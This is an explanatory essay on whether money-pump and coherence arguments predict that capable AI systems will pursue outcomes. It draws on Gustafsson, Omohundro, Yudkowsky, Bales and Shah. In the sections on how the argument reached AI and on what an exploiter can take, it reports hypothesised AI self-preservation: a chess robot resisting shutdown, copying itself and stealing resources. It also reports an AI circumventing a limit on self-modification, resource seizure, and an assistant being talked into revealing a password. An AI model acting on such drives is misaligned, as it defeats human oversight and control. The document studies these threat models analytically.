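# Do money-pump arguments give an agent goals, or only stop it wasting resources?

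## Money pumps, sure losses and kinds of aim

A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent by its own preferences but together leave it worse off than if it had not traded. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. Some writers on artificial intelligence go further and use them to predict that highly capable AI systems will come to pursue outcomes in the world.

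The simplest money pump uses three options. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program) that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and a dollar, and will pay one cent to swap its fruit for one it prefers. A trader makes three offers.

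| Offer | Fruit the agent gives up | Fruit it holds afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | apple | $1.00 |
| 1 | apple | quince | $0.99 |
| 2 | quince | pear | $0.98 |
| 3 | pear | apple | $0.97 |

The agent has an apple again and has lost three cents. Nobody deceived it, and every swap gave it a fruit it liked better. The trader can repeat the cycle, and after 33 rounds the agent has one cent left. Here the trader is the exploiter, the term for any person or process whose trades produce the loss.

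Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) traces the first money pump to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and the term "money pump" to 1965. In his retelling, a dean gets a new professor to swap through three job contracts and back to the first, at $20 a swap, or $60 a round.

The agent in the table is short-sighted and judges each offer as though no other would follow. An agent that knows the whole sequence in advance can reason backwards. Once it holds the pear, it will pay to get the apple, so taking the pear means ending up with the apple and three cents less. It prefers the quince to that, so it stops at the quince, having paid one cent for a fruit it likes better than the one it began with, and the pump fails. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the standard version, and he builds other versions to catch agents who look ahead. He also requires that the agent know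 the whole set-up beforehand, since an agent that loses to someone better informed need not be irrational.

Bets can exploit an agent in a similar way. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagines someone who gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. Suppose someone offers this person 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple now. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and they lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands. This is a sure loss, meaning one that occurs however uncertain events turn out and that the agent could have avoided. Philosophers call a set of bets with this effect a Dutch book.

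### Preferences, utility and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

An agent prefers X to Y, roughly, if it is disposed to choose X over Y. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. The fruit agent's preferences are circular, so they are not transitive.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. No such function fits the fruit agent. The apple's number would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's, which would make the apple's number higher than itself.

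Expected utility extends the idea to uncertain outcomes by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In Yudkowsky's example, an apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take one apple, toss a fair coin, and give back one orange on heads or three plums on tails. The offer has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple, so an agent with these utilities trades.

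The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when an agent's choices must fit this pattern. Their theorem concerns preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the form Gustafsson uses, it has four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
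- **Transitivity.** The rule above, applied to prospects.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third prospect into two others, at the same odds, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when the odds of X are good enough, and loses to Y when they are bad enough.

The theorem states that an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if it had a utility function and always favoured the prospect with the higher expected utility. In symbols, there is a function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o), where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X. The agent need not store or compute utilities, and doubling every utility or adding a million to each would leave the described choices unchanged.

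The theorem connects four conditions to a way of choosing, but it doesn't involve trades or losses, and it gives an agent no reason to meet the conditions. Money pumps are meant to supply that reason. For independence, Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss first decides whether the person can win anything.

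The exploiter sets a switch to the certain million and announces a coin toss. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets whatever the switch selects. Before the toss, the agent pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the agent pays another cent to move it back. It has then paid one cent on heads or two on tails, when leaving the switch alone would have cost nothing.

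Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for the theorem's axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something that is almost a money pump. The 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* argues that writers on AI safety often cite theorems that do not exist. These theorems would show that an agent must either look like an expected utility maximiser or risk pursuing a strategy that some other available strategy beats. Much of that dispute is about completeness. The argument below can largely set it aside, because it concerns what would follow for an agent's aims even if the pumps worked.

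### Final aims and what they can be about

An agent pursues a final aim for its own sake and an instrumental aim as a means to something else. If a woman plays the cello because she loves playing, then playing is one of her final aims. Catching the bus to rehearsal is an instrumental aim, which she would drop if the rehearsal moved to her living room.

Some final aims are outcome aims, which concern how the world turns out, whichever actions bring it about. A gardener who wants a garden without slugs will be as happy if a hedgehog eats them as if he picks them off himself.

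An action-based aim concerns what the agent itself does, such as keeping a rule or following an instruction. Someone with the action-based aim of not reading her sister's diary leaves it shut, even if reading it would show her how to stop three other people from reading diaries. If she instead aimed for as little diary-reading in the world as possible, she might read it. Philosophers have long allowed for such aims. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, for example, describes people as acting for the sake of values that are not merely "to be promoted".

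A bounded aim is one that the agent can fully meet, or that concerns only a limited task, place or period. Making tea for four guests this afternoon is an example, since a fifth cup would add nothing. A bounded aim can be an outcome aim, like making the tea, or an action-based one, like keeping a secret until Friday.

### How the argument reached AI

Money pumps entered thinking about AI mainly through a September 2007 lecture, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007). Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving software, wanted to predict what such software would become after redesigning itself many times. The classical theorems started from conditions that a rational agent ought to accept, but he saw no reason why an AI that had developed in some complicated way should accept them. He therefore based the argument on wasted resources instead.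 He defined a "vulnerability" as anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view.

His example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore wastes time and energy driving in circles, even though no one is swindling him. He also describes a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours at a time, every day for a month. He argues that evolution weeds out such waste only in situations that actually occur, and few birds had encountered shiny bumpers. A system that inspects its own design could look for all its vulnerabilities, including ones no rival has yet found, and would have an incentive to remove them. By the theorem, a system with no vulnerabilities left behaves as an expected utility maximiser.

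The second half of his argument goes from there to behaviour. Whatever a system wants, more matter, energy, space and time usually help it get more of it, so he expects four "drives" in almost any such system:

- efficiency, or doing more with the resources it already has;
- self-preservation;
- acquisition of further resources;
- creativity, the search for new ways to raise its expected utility.

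Efficiency and acquisition are separate items on this list. A household can save electricity by turning off unused lights, or acquire more by taking it from a neighbour. In Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the drives lead a chess-playing robot to resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, all in order to play more chess. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind that lecture, uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

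Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gave many readers in AI safety their standard version of the argument. He replaces the fruit with pizza toppings. His agent pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, takes onion for free, then mushroom for free, and ends with the slice it started with and a penny less. He calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy does strictly better. He adds that the penny can stand for the time the agent spent swapping slices, which nobody else gains.

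The essay then discusses a hospital administrator who must divide a fixed budget between ways of saving lives. It ends by claiming that if humans cannot see a very advanced AI working against its own preferences, they should by default expect it to look at least approximately like an expected utility maximiser. This claim about how the AI looks is weaker than Omohundro's prediction that the system will rebuild itself.

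Both steps of Omohundro's argument drew objections early on. The LessWrong post *AI prediction case study 5* accepts that an agent outside the expected-utility pattern will predictably lose assets in certain circumstances, but replies that this does not directly imply that the AI will be driven to become a maximiser. According to AI Impacts, the pressure to become consistent works only if the agent can detect the flaw in its preferences, the likely loss is large enough to make the flaw a priority, the prospect of loss moves the agent to become consistent, and the agent can change its own preferences. AI Impacts still concludes that there is some pressure, perhaps so weak that it is often irrelevant. It also notes that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function.

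### The argument under test

Neither Omohundro nor Yudkowsky claims that avoiding losses settles what an agent wants. Omohundro said in 2007 that people could still build these systems with whatever preferences they liked. Yudkowsky points out that at least six orderings of the three toppings would stop the pump, and that his argument favours none of them. The thesis under test goes further, holding that exploitation can make an agent thrifty and that thrift is compatible with final aims that are not dangerous. It has four premises.

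1. An exploiter can take only what the agent can hand over. That means tradeable resources, things such as money, time, compute (computing power) or access, which the agent can give away and which serve many purposes. The trader took three cents from the fruit agent and could not have taken its fondness for apples.
2. To stop the losses, the agent need only manage those resources consistently.
3. Consistent management leaves the agent's final aims open. A thrifty agent might want to win chess games, to keep its promises or to make tea for four.
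4. An agent whose final aims are action-based or bounded lacks the danger of an outcome-seeker, such as the chess robot that steals in order to play more chess.

If all four hold, money-pump arguments give no reason to expect that a capable AI system will turn into something like the chess robot. They give reason to expect only that it will avoid wasting resources as it pursues goals that came from somewhere else, presumably its training or its designers.

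People drawn to the thesis that money-pump arguments only stop an agent wasting resources care about it because part of the basic case for existential risk from AI seems to depend on the opposite view. *There are no coherence theorems* calls coherence arguments, which include money-pump arguments, "a moderately important part" of that case. If these arguments show only that an agent should avoid waste, that part of the case needs another foundation, and developers could hope to build very capable systems that waste nothing but want only to follow instructions or finish the job at hand. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, though sympathetic to Omohundro, leaves some room for this, since it allows that an AI with the goal of using as few resources as possible would be limited in its growth and power.

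Those on the other side worry that an agent that avoids waste is closer to being dangerous than the premises suggest. *Consequentialists* sets out one reading of Yudkowsky, on which being an agent that pursues outcomes just means steadily accumulating resources. On this reading, a system that keeps getting better at managing its resources is already partway to being such an agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, start from the concern that an AI with harmless goals may do serious harm through the side effects of pursuing them.

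Bounded aims do not reassure everyone either. The Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence* describes a computer whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. The computer tries to turn the whole Earth into a bigger computer to finish the task, even though a single correct proof would fully meet its goal. For action-based aims, Omohundro's 2008 lecture considered an AI with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code. He expected the AI to try to get around the revulsion, perhaps by building a second program to make the changes.

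## What an exploiter can take from an agent

Whether an exploiter can take only tradeable resources depends on what counts as a loss. By one measure, the agent has lost if it ends up with less money, time or compute than it would have had by refusing every offer. By the other, it has lost if it ends up with a result it ranks below another it could have had.

For the fruit agent the two measures match, since it has three cents less and would rather have them. They often differ. A woman who swaps her house for a smaller one near her grandchildren has fewer resources but no complaint. If she works a double shift on the day of her daughter's wedding when she would rather have been there, she has more money but an outcome she likes less.

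### What the money stands for

Gustafsson uses the second measure. The dean in his story collects cash, but his definitions rely on what he calls a souring, a version of an option that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A job contract minus $20 is a souring of that contract, and so is the same contract with a longer commute. He notes that money has no special connection to rationality, so someone who doesn't prefer having more of it isn't irrational to lose it freely.

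The main assumption of money-pump arguments, on his account, is a rule he calls the Principle of Unexploitability. Suppose an agent knows what choices it faces, and the only plan that amounts to refusing every offer would leave it with X. The rule forbids a plan that would leave it with a souring of X, which it likes less than X. In other words, it is irrational to pay knowingly, "in some currency you care about", for what you could have kept for free.

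One of his pumps for agents who look ahead, the Upfront Money Pump, shows the rule at work. The fruit agent again prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. It holds an apple and knows that these offers are coming:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays a cent, keeps the apple and hears no more offers | Offer 2 follows |
| 2 | It swaps the apple for a pear and hears no more offers | Offer 3 follows |
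| 3 | It swaps the apple for a quince | It keeps the apple and has paid nothing |

The agent works backwards. At offer 3 it would take the quince, so offer 2 is a choice between a pear and a quince, and it would take the pear. That makes offer 1 a choice between a pear and an apple minus a cent, so it pays the cent, although it could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Instead of a cent, the agent could lose ten minutes waiting or receive a bruised apple, provided it still prefers the bruised apple to the pear. If adding a penny to an option never reverses the agent's preferences, a longer version of the pump costs it more than $1,000,000.

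Gustafsson assumes a good deal about the agent:

- It knows as much as the exploiter about what is coming.
- Its preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last.
- It predicts its own later choices and reasons back from them. It also trusts itself to choose rationally at any point it can reach without a mistake.
- Only the options still open to it affect its choice. Whatever it could have had earlier is a sunk cost.
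- If it prefers one thing to another, there is some price, perhaps tiny, that it would pay to get the one it prefers.

Critics have attacked the fourth assumption in particular. An agent that resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and stuck to its plan, would keep its apple. Gustafsson objects that at offer 3 this agent would be turning down a quince it prefers for the sake of a plan whose reasons no longer apply. *Money Pump with Foresight* accepts that nobody can exploit such a resolute agent, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an unsigned blog post, rejects the assumption outright because an agent may have reason to care about more than the branch of events it happens to be in. Whether resoluteness is rational perhaps matters less for predicting AI, since a system that keeps to its plans avoids this loss either way, while its preferences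 stay circular.

The second assumption is that the agent's preferences stay fixed, which is partly why the trader can't take away its fondness for apples. The pump therefore can't be evidence that real exploitation leaves an agent's aims unchanged. Gustafsson also says that if an agent has to change its preferences to escape the pump, the argument has succeeded, because the original preferences were the problem.

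### Hard cases

If the fruit agent cares about fruit and not at all about money, an exploiter can empty its bank account without making it worse off by its own ranking. To cause a loss, the exploiter would have to impose something the agent dislikes, such as bruises. AI Impacts also frames the argument about AI this way, saying that an agent with inconsistent preferences risks losing things it values.

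It isn't obvious that every agent has a suitable currency. *On Money-Pump Arguments* suggests that pumps may need some resource of which the agent always wants more. Gustafsson needs only the last assumption on his list. He considers the objection that some agents care only about things that come in whole units, so an exploiter can't charge them a small amount. He replies that the exploiter can charge in probability. The agent accepts a small chance of the worse version, and the exploiter profits only sometimes but never risks a loss. For example, a host might want to make tea for four guests this afternoon and care about nothing else. Taking his spare change doesn't hurt him, but a trade that makes him slightly more likely to run out of milk does, because it lowers his chance of meeting his final aim.

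The opposite case is an agent that gives money away. A mother may send her son money every month, with no conditions, because she wants him to be happy and thinks this is the surest way. Someone else might give everything to a friend who shares all his aims and is better at achieving them. Both can lose money without limit, yet by their own ranking they are better off after every transfer. These cases are a problem for any argument that fixes the currency in advance, with an axiom that no agent will hand over limitless dollars for nothing, and then derives something about the agent's goals.

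To exclude these givers, the axiom would need the further assumption that the agent wants the money for some other purpose, which is already a claim about the final aims the axiom was supposed to establish. The axiom may still describe most commercial AI systems well, since a company would soon replace a trading program that gave its profits to strangers, but then the evidence about the program's aims comes from what companies want.

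Money is also unusually simple, because one dollar is as good as another and whoever hands one over no longer has it. If a caller talks an AI assistant that runs a small firm's office into sharing the password to the accounts, the assistant still has the password and has lost almost no money or time, yet it may rank this result far below one in which it had kept quiet. Permission to read a folder works in the same way. Labour does get used up, but the caller can't save an hour of invoice-sorting for later. A promise may take nothing from the agent on the day it is made and then restrict what the agent can do for months.

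A password counts as a tradeable resource because the assistant can hand it over and it serves many purposes, whereas a promise to water a neighbour's plants serves only one. Passwords and promises have no common unit, so an exploiter can't easily take them a little at a time, and the whole loss may come from a single bad swap.

Under Gustafsson's definition, an exploiter can nonetheless take any of them. Take a professor with circular preferences over three jobs who also cares, for its own sake, about keeping her word. Suppose that in each job she would break a small promise to a friend to get the job she prefers to it. After three swaps she is back in her first job with three broken promises. Her bank balance hasn't changed, so careful budgeting would not have protected her. If she would never break a promise for any job, the exploiter can't get her to break one directly, though it might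 still get her to accept a series of small risks of breaking one.

The dean in this version takes nothing he can use. An exploiter seeking profit will usually want something it can spend or sell, which is a practical reason to expect most losses to be in tradeable resources. The reason doesn't apply to someone who enjoys doing harm, or to a process with no motives, like the driver's circular route around San Francisco Bay.

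### Losing something and missing a gain

A shopkeeper who drops a $100 note down a drain and another who never claims a $100 refund she could have had by asking are both $100 poorer than they could have been. Economists treat the two losses alike because they count the cost of a choice as the value of the best alternative given up (its opportunity cost). How the loss came about makes no difference to deciding what to do next.

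A money-pump argument needs a narrower standard, the Principle of Unexploitability, which compares the agent's result with what it would have had by walking away. The shopkeeper who missed her refund has therefore not broken it. Gustafsson considers dropping this restriction and counting an agent as irrational whenever it ends up with a worse version of something it could have had. He says this would make money pumps much easier to build, but would also rule out preferences that have nothing wrong with them.

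His reason comes from cases with endless offers. Suppose someone offers an agent one dollar, then another, without end. The agent can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer it must return all the money and pay a fee. An agent that stops at $50 could have had $51 by accepting one more offer, and the same is true wherever it stops, so everyone who likes money ends up with less than they could have had. But the agent with $50 is still $50 better off than if it had refused the first offer, so it would be odd to call it a victim.

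Gustafsson's argument for completeness, the condition that the agent can compare any two options, uses a stronger principle than avoiding losses. Suppose someone holds an orange and can't compare oranges with apples. She neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good, and a cent's difference doesn't change that. She knows that a trader will first offer an apple for her orange and then, if she refuses, an apple for her orange and a cent. She refuses the first offer and accepts the second. By her own ranking she has lost nothing, since she doesn't prefer the orange to an apple and one cent less. But she could have had the apple without paying the cent, so her pair of choices is irrational on the stronger principle. Anyone who thinks only losses count can accept the pump against circular preferences and reject this argument.

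*There are no coherence theorems* groups the various phrases for these failures under the heading of dominated strategies, but the difference between losing resources and missing gains affects how far the pressure on an agent goes. An agent that refuses every trade never falls below where it started by trading, however many good offers it passes up. If missed gains counted as well, the same argument would push an agent to collect every dollar it would rather have, not just to avoid wasting the dollars it already has.

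### Whether anyone will do the taking

Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational can't depend on which situations they happen to run into, so one possible money pump is enough to show irrationality, however unlikely the agent is to meet it. That defence doesn't support a prediction about AI, because a loss that never happens doesn't make a company retrain its system or give the system a reason to alter itself. The exploiter may also need to be persistent, as the pump in *Money Pump with Foresight* requires.

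The philosopher Adam Bales takes up the prediction in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* As Harris explains in a plain-language summary, the paper examines three claims that would together let people predict how AI systems behave:

1. AI will avoid exploitation.
2. Avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility.
3. People can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

Bales argues that all three are false.

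Against the first, Bales points to companies. They face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Boards have kept majority voting, so presumably the flaw does little harm or voting has benefits that make up for it. Bales admits that this evidence is only suggestive. A board also controls its own agenda, and no outsider can charge it for voting on one motion after another, so it is protected from exploitation even if its preferences are circular.

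He also cites findings that animals tend to choose more consistently than humans. If so, greater intelligence does not necessarily make an agent more consistent, perhaps because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

Bales then weighs what an AI system would gain from complete immunity. Immunity has no benefit if nobody would have exploited the system anyway. For a loss to be likely, someone has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means. If the circular preferences concern a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. The immunity also covers only losses that come from the structure of an agent's preferences. Fraudsters rely on false information, investors on knowing the market better, and armies on threats. An agent with consistent preferences can lose its savings to any of them.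 The caller who got the office assistant to reveal its password most likely lied, in which case no money pump was involved.

Becoming immune by making preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into something else, such as understanding financial markets. Doing this in full generality is computationally intractable, meaning the calculation grows too large for any realistic computer. Bales doesn't think this is decisive, since a system can work with a coarser description of the world or settle for an approximation.

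An agent can also lose when it designs its own successor. Suppose the fruit agent builds a consistent replacement that prefers apples to quinces. The replacement will pay a cent to turn a quince into an apple. The original prefers quinces to apples, so it sees the replacement as paying to make things worse.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. His argument still allows that AI systems may come close to avoiding exploitation in situations they are likely to meet, especially where somebody is likely to try to exploit them. This weaker claim seems right, and it is enough for the thesis about thrift, which doesn't need an agent that is safe in every imaginable situation. It is harder to say how strong the pressure will be. Bales leaves open whether AI systems are more exposed than people, for instance because an adversary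 might get hold of their source code.

The second claim fails because of continuity, the condition on gambles for which Gustafsson found only an almost-pump. Suppose an agent prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death, and would not risk death for the extra dollar, however small the risk. It holds a gamble that pays $2 with a probability of 99.9999 per cent and otherwise kills it. It will swap the gamble for a certain $1.99, because it prefers $1.99 to $1 and $1 to the gamble. In effect it pays a cent to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it would pay the same to remove a risk of one in a trillion.

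Bales calls this quasi-exploitability. It may look foolish, but the agent gets something it wants for its cent, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss. An agent can therefore avoid every sure loss and still violate continuity, a condition of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Bales sees no strong reason to expect AI to avoid quasi-exploitability, which may even be appropriate when the stakes are extremely high. Someone who wants to keep the expected-utility model could assume continuity or use an existing model that doesn't require it.

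The third claim fails because any behaviour maximises some utility function, as AI Impacts also notes. Knowing that a system maximises expected utility is therefore not enough to predict what it will do next. Assumptions about how developers train AI systems could narrow the possible functions, but Bales wonders whether the predictions would then come entirely from those assumptions.

His results partly support the thesis and partly undermine it. If avoiding exploitation doesn't determine an agent's utility function, it doesn't determine its final aims either. But if AI systems needn't avoid every kind of exploitation, some may go on wasting money in ways that nobody finds worth exploiting.

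### How much of the premise survives

The premise is roughly right about what an exploiter can gain, though some gains, such as a promise, may not serve many purposes. It is wrong about what an agent can lose, which may be anything the agent ranks, including part of a final aim. The difference doesn't matter for an agent that cares only about money, time and compute. An agent that also cares about keeping secrets or promises has to be consistent in what it will trade them for, and managing its money and time well won't achieve that. The second premise, that consistent management of tradeable resources is enough to stop the losses, therefore needs a broader account of what the agent manages.

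## What has to count as an outcome for the argument to have content

If a loss depends on the agent's own ranking, we can't say that an agent wastes its resources without knowing what sort of thing it ranks. Omohundro's driver wastes petrol going round San Francisco Bay if all he wants is to be in the right city, but not if he enjoys the drive.

An agent can have preferences over at least three kinds of thing: histories, which are whole sequences of situations and actions; states, which are snapshots of the world at one time; and resource holdings, which cover only how much money, time, compute and so on the agent has left.

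| What the driver ranks | What he compares | Is the round trip a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings of resources | A full tank and a half-empty one | Yes |
| States | Being in Palo Alto with a full tank, and being in Palo Alto with a half-empty one | Yes, if he would rather have the petrol |
| Histories | An afternoon in Palo Alto and an afternoon driving round the bay | Only if he would rather have stayed put |

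If outcomes are states of the world at a single time, they leave out things that people care about. A novelist might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year doesn't show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Similarly, a pianist might want to play a piece all the way through, but the last chord sounds the same whether or not she played the rest. Holdings of resources leave out even more, because a list of someone's money and free hours doesn't show what they want them for. Histories leave out nothing, but if outcomes are whole histories, any behavior fits some consistent set of preferences, so the argument rules nothing out.

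### Why consistency over histories excludes no behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a recipe for turning any agent into a perfect maximiser in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action the agent could take next. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action after each history. Now define

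U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step. Any agent that acts differently scores 0 at least once, so whatever the original agent does, it has the highest total.

Shah applies the recipe to a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it twitches at each of 100 steps, for a score of 100. If it had accepted a dollar to keep still at step 40, it would have scored at most 99. By this utility function, it would be right to refuse the dollar, and nobody can exploit it. Shah doubts that exploiting such a robot even makes sense, because it is hard to see the robot as having any preferences.

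The recipe also works for the fruit agent. The agent gets a point for each of its three swaps, and any history in which it turns one down scores less. It therefore most prefers the history that ends with an apple and 97 cents.

A money pump cannot work on an agent that ranks histories, because the pump has to return the agent to an outcome it had before. The fruit agent's second apple comes at the end of a history with three swaps in it, so for this agent it is a different outcome from the first apple. Whatever the agent chooses next, its choices never form a cycle.

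The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions don't help much here. Most of them concern gambles, but someone watching an agent sees a single history with no probabilities attached. The observer can satisfy the remaining condition, transitivity, by ranking the history that happened above those that didn't. An observer who knew how the agent would choose between gambles it never faced could test the conditions, but someone who knows only that a system is intelligent doesn't know this.

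Shah rejects only the inference from "this agent is intelligent" to "this agent has goals". He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, but says this is a fact about the people who build AI and does not follow from rationality. He also expects a system that explicitly stores a utility function to pursue goals most of the time, since a function has to be fairly simple to be stored.

Like Bales's results, his argument leaves final aims open, but it also raises a problem for the thesis about thrift. If an agent may rank whole histories however it likes, consistency doesn't make it thrifty, because it can count every cent it spends as part of the history it wanted.

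### How finely to describe an option

The philosopher John Broome raised the same problem in 1991, well before anyone applied it to AI. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells his example. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly.

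His preferences are circular, yet he can explain each of them. The usual way to defend him is to split staying at home into two outcomes, one where he has turned down Rome and one where he has been a coward. He ranks the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second, so his preferences are no longer circular.

Broome saw that any agent can be defended in this way. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can make its preferences transitive by splitting A into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C". If we are always allowed to do this, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

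Filipović uses the example of Herb to show when someone shouldn't be able to defend cyclic preferences by redescribing the outcomes. Herb is an investor whose only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each company when he sees it next to another. A broker could use him as a money pump. Herb could say that "Fiat when the alternative was Renault" is a different investment from "Fiat when the alternative was Volkswagen". But the two have the same return, and given his objective, only differences in return count, so he has lost money by his own standard.

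Broome answers that some differences may not rationally matter. If a difference between two outcomes does not make it rational to prefer one to the other, then either people should treat them as the same outcome, or they may treat them as different but must be indifferent between them. On this view Maurice is not irrational if staying at home really would be cowardly. The drawback is that rationality then restricts which things people may care about, as well as how their preferences fit together.

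The philosopher James Dreier wanted to avoid that consequence. He sympathises with a view, going back to David Hume, that no single preference is irrational and reason can object only to combinations of preferences. In *Rational preference* (Dreier, 1996), he hopes to show that decision theory can supply most of an account of practical rationality. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out Dreier's reply to Broome.

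Dreier asks Maurice to imagine comparing mountaineering with "staying at home when the alternative was Rome". Nobody could ever face that choice, but Maurice may still have a preference about it. If he prefers staying at home in that case, he cares about what he is turning down, and his preferences are in order. If he hadn't noticed the circle in his preferences, or noticed it and didn't care, they are irrational.

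Mamou objects with the example of a second traveller, Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But she prefers home to Rome, because she gets homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed behind. The comparison that Dreier put to Maurice reveals nothing unusual in her case, although her preferences seem as reasonable as his. Dreier could have her make every such comparison, but then an agent would have to examine a long list of impossible choices before it could call itself rational.

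It is hard to say which differences matter on Broome's answer. Filipović imagines Maurice staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains and feeling silly because he had just refused to climb one. It isn't clear whether feeling silly makes a difference as cowardice does. If it does, Herb's hatred of holding Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen may make one too. Filipović would rather give up the fine-grained descriptions and accept that transitivity is required in some areas of life and not in others. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't determine whether that description is right.

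Money-pump arguments have the same gap. They can show that Herb is irrational if returns are all he wants, but not that returns are all he wants.

### Only what is still attainable

Money pumps also assume that only the options still open to an agent, not its past, affect its choice. This is Gustafsson's fourth assumption. The economist Peter Hammond built a theorem on this idea in 1988 and gave a refined version in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo 2026) reports that Hammond regards the refined version as an advance on the original.

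Hammond represents decisions as trees. At some branching points the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance or some uncertain event determines it. Each path ends in a consequence. When the agent is partway through a tree, the rest is a smaller tree, and the agent should treat it as if it had started there. Hammond then asks under what conditions an agent's preferences between pairs of consequences can guide it through every finite tree without leading to a consequence it could have foreseen regretting.

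He borrows an example of regret from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trivial, but then he realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car, and that he was about to make a mistake.

According to the theorem, an agent can avoid such regrets in every tree exactly when its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a related condition for events without given probabilities. Continuity doesn't follow, so Hammond has to assume it separately to derive expected utility.

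The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. This violates independence, which implies that if she doesn't mind which child gets the treat, she should also be indifferent between giving it to Abigail and tossing a coin.

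Suppose the coin favours Abigail. If only what is still attainable matters, the mother faces the same choice as before, between giving Abigail the treat for certain and tossing a coin, and she prefers a toss. She would pay a cent to toss again, and another cent after that, until she ran out of money. In practice she tells Benjamin that he has had his chance and gives Abigail the treat. She loses no money because she takes into account the chance Benjamin has already had.

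Decision theorists call the assumption she rejects consequentialism, a narrower use of the word than in ethics. It means that an agent at a choice point ignores how it got there. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating Under Nonexpected Utility?* describes giving up this assumption as the most common response to Hammond among economists who reject expected utility, including Machina. On their view, the agent keeps to the plan it made at the start. Others accept that the agent will depart from its first plan, and have it choose with that in mind.

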